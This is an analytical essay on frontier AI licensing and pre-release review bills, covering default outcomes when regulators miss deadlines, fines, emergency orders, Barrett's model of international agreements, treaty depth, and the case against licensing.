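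Regulators are often short of staff, and officials who fear blame usually find it easiest to do nothing. The default rule matters most when officials hesitate, because inaction keeps a product off the market if firms need approval before selling it, but leaves it on the market if they may sell it until the regulator stops them.

The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would make developers give the National Security Agency access to their most powerful models before release. MeriTalk reports that the agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but they could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline.

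Suppose the NSA can finish five reviews in 60 days. If ten developers each submit a model in the same week, five models can go on sale without a finished review. Competition already pushes developers to release at about the same time, so this can happen even if they don't plan it together.

American merger law has had a similar default since the 1970s. Companies planning a large merger notify the government, usually wait 30 days, and may then go ahead if it hasn't acted. But if the government asks for more documents, the final waiting period starts only once the companies have substantially complied. The same provision in an AI law would stop developers from using up the 60 days by answering slowly.

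A ban until approval has the opposite weakness, because a slow regulator can hold back a safe product indefinitely. How long a wait is worthwhile depends on the risk. If one unreviewed model in a hundred would cause harm of 2,000, and a review would catch it, the review prevents an average harm of 20 per model. If each month of delay loses benefits worth 5, it's worth waiting up to four months.

A ban on selling products before they are approved gives companies a reason to want a well-staffed regulator. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the FDA works to deadlines. Missing a deadline doesn't lead to automatic approval, but deadlines may still cause rushed decisions. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs,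 although the FDA disputed their data.

| Measure | Control over release | If the government does nothing | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 | None; developers may offer access for up to 30 days | The developer may release | In force |
| American AI Security Act | NSA review for 30 days, plus a possible 30 | The developer may release after the deadline | Introduced on 10 November; in House committees |
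| AI Kill Switch Act | None before release; emergency orders after an incident | The model stays on the market | Introduced on 23 July; in a House committee |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | The developer may not release | New Senate bill |

Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

Under the Kill Switch Act, government inaction favours the developer until the government issues an emergency order, and favours the government after that. The developer can ask the Homeland Security secretary to reconsider the order, but must obey it in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails, and the developer can go to a federal appeals court.

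The order might not have been available after the attack on Hugging Face, because the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and the attack began inside a test. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* therefore describes the attack as a warning that prompted the bill, not necessarily an incident that would have triggered it. The bill's coverage could also shrink as computing gets cheaper. It applies to systems that used more than $100 million of computing power at current prices, so a developer could later build an equally capable model below the threshold. The department could correct for this when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires it to do every year.

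Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could be fined up to $2 million for each day of an ordinary violation and up to $20 million for each day it defied an emergency order. The June draft that preceded the bill set a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. An ordinary violation lasting 100 days could therefore bring a fine of $200 million under the bill, but $1 million under the draft if a court counted it as a single violation. A fine of $20 million a day comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company with more revenue than that from a model could keep selling it and pay the fine. But the government could also ask a court to order the company to stop.

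A minimum fine makes it harder for a regulator to settle for a token amount, which a maximum fine allows. S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill from 2025, sets a minimum of $1 million a day for releasing an advanced system without complying with a federal evaluation programme. Officials can still decide not to impose a fine at all.

Unlike all these bills, the White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, relies on developers to volunteer. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The final text, however, states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. This limits what agencies can do under the order, but Congress could still pass a licensing law.

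Regulatory practice already differs from the written rules. The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act point out that the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to two of Anthropic's models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. Hashim and colleagues think Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which requires approval before release, would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. An informal licensing requirement can stop a release as effectively as a formal one, but the developer can't be sure what it has to do to get approval.

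The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block a release. It could also limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities. But apart from the emergency powers, most of it would not take effect for 18 months. A long wait gives opponents time to organise. The EU, for example, postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems six days before they were due to start.

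A licence that expires can make punishment easier. Under Jayapal's framework, AI companies would need a new charter every ten years, so the authorities could end a company's right to operate by not renewing its charter. But companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress. They would have to win over a majority there every ten years, which would give them a strong reason to spend heavily on elections.

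### Countries that stay out

A national regime can't bind developers in countries that refuse to join it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked how many countries would stay in an agreement if any of them could leave.

Suppose ten identical countries each choose how much effort, x, to put into safety. Each unit of effort by any country benefits every country by 1. A country's effort costs it x²/2 in total. A country acting alone stops at x = 1, because beyond that, extra effort would cost it more than it gained. If k countries agree to do what is best for them as a group, each extra unit is worth k to the group, so each member chooses x = k.

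Now suppose one member leaves.

- It cuts its own effort from k to 1, which saves it (k² − 1)/2.
- It loses k − 1 in benefits from its own lower effort.
- The remaining k − 1 members no longer take its interests into account, so each cuts its effort from k to k − 1. The country that left loses another k − 1 in benefits.

It gains by leaving if

(k² − 1)/2 > 2(k − 1).

Dividing both sides by k − 1 gives (k + 1)/2 > 2, or k > 3. So no agreement with more than three members lasts, however many countries there are.

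| Members | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

Without an agreement, each country gets 9.5, and all ten would be far better off if they all joined one. Barrett found that larger agreements can last when the costs and benefits are different, but mostly where cooperation achieves little.

The limit of three applies when members can't restrict trade with a country that leaves or pay it to stay. A country that leaves an agreement among all ten gains 31.5, so the other nine could keep it in with trade penalties that reduce its gain by 3.5 each, as long as they were willing to bear their own losses from the reduced trade. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, banned trade in those chemicals with countries outside it. It later added a fund to help poorer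 countries meet its requirements, and every country has now joined.

Trade penalties are available in AI too, because chips come from few suppliers and a developer that leaves Europe still has to follow the EU's rules to sell there. Few countries have leading AI developers, so a limit of three countries is also less discouraging than it is for climate policy.

But a country that leaves an AI agreement might gain more than it does in Barrett's model, because it saves the cost of safety and could also take the lead in a race. In the model, a third member is indifferent between staying and leaving, so any extra gain from leaving reduces the agreement to two members. If the extra gain is above 0.5, even those two won't stay. The model also assumes that every country's effort counts equally. If one careless country could cause a disaster for everyone, an agreement that left it out might achieve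 very little.

### Rules that are easy to obey

A regime can avoid defections by requiring little. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue that many treaties require little more than countries would have done anyway. They use this to explain why countries usually comply despite weak enforcement, which other scholars had taken as evidence that enforcement matters less than people think. They define a treaty's depth as the gap between what it requires and what countries would have done without it, and argue that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement.

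Suppose all ten countries in Barrett's example agree on the same effort, x. A country that secretly goes back to an effort of 1 while the others keep their promise gains (x − 1)²/2.

| Effort required | Each country's gain from the agreement | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 28 | 8 |
| 10 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

A treaty that requires an effort of 1.1 needs almost no enforcement, and full compliance with it proves very little. A moderate rule can be a good choice because, in the table, an effort of 5 brings more than two-thirds of the possible gain with only about a fifth of the temptation to cheat.

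This applies to domestic law too. Perfect compliance with SB 53 wouldn't show that the law makes AI safer, because each developer decides what its framework requires. A more informative test would compare what developers do with what they would have done without the law, for example by looking at policies and releases from before it took effect.

An easy rule can be a reasonable start if governments later tighten it. The Montreal Protocol first required its members only to halve their use of certain chemicals. It came to require them to stop altogether because governments kept amending it.

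### The case against licensing

Some critics think such a regime could last and do harm, for example by protecting the largest companies. If getting and keeping a licence costs $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 40% for one that earns $50 million. Thomas replies that training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so compliance adds little to the barrier. This is fair for today's largest models, but less so for a new company that finds a cheaper way to build one. Thresholds can exempt small companies, as the Kill Switch Act does by covering only those that earn at least $500 million from the technology. The objection is much stronger against Jayapal's framework, which would require even small AI companies to have a charter.

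Critics also expect licensing to slow innovation. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warns that companies would aim only to meet the government's standard rather than compete to be safer. The article blames years of approvals and paperwork for the lack of a commercial drone industry in America. Studies of drug regulation offer more careful evidence. Peltzman estimated in 1973 that a 1962 law requiring proof that drugs work had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Later research found that drug development had also become less productive in Britain, though the decline was smaller, so the law probably explains only part of the fall in America.

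Thierer's warning fits the model in which a weak rule lets a developer stop its own safety work. But competition on safety works only if customers can tell which products are safe, and competition led Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause. The loss from delay also depends on what happens by default, since a review that must end within 60 days delays a safe model by at most two months, whereas a ban until approval could delay it indefinitely.

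The most serious objection is that licensing gives officials power over a technology that many people may come to depend on. Under the Kill Switch Act, one secretary would decide whether an incident had occurred, choose the response and hear the first appeal, and the bill sets no expiry date for orders. Thierer thinks officials are "far more likely" to misuse such a power than to stop an emergency with it. A president could use it to threaten a developer that had criticised him, or spare one that had supported him.

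Protection against abuse of regulatory power conflicts with protection against weak enforcement. Any one of several authorities should be able to stop a model alone if the main danger is that officials will relent, but several should have to agree if the main danger is abuse. Suppose three authorities decide independently, and each would stop a dangerous model 80% of the time and a safe one 5% of the time.

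| Who can stop a model | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 99% | 14% |
| Only all three together | 51% | About 0.01% |

A law can reduce the conflict by setting different rules for short and long halts. A single official could stop a model for ten days, for example, after which the order would lapse unless a court extended it. Officials could act quickly in an emergency, and a developer that had done nothing wrong would lose days instead of its business. But the court would have only ten days to judge the evidence, much of which the developer would hold.
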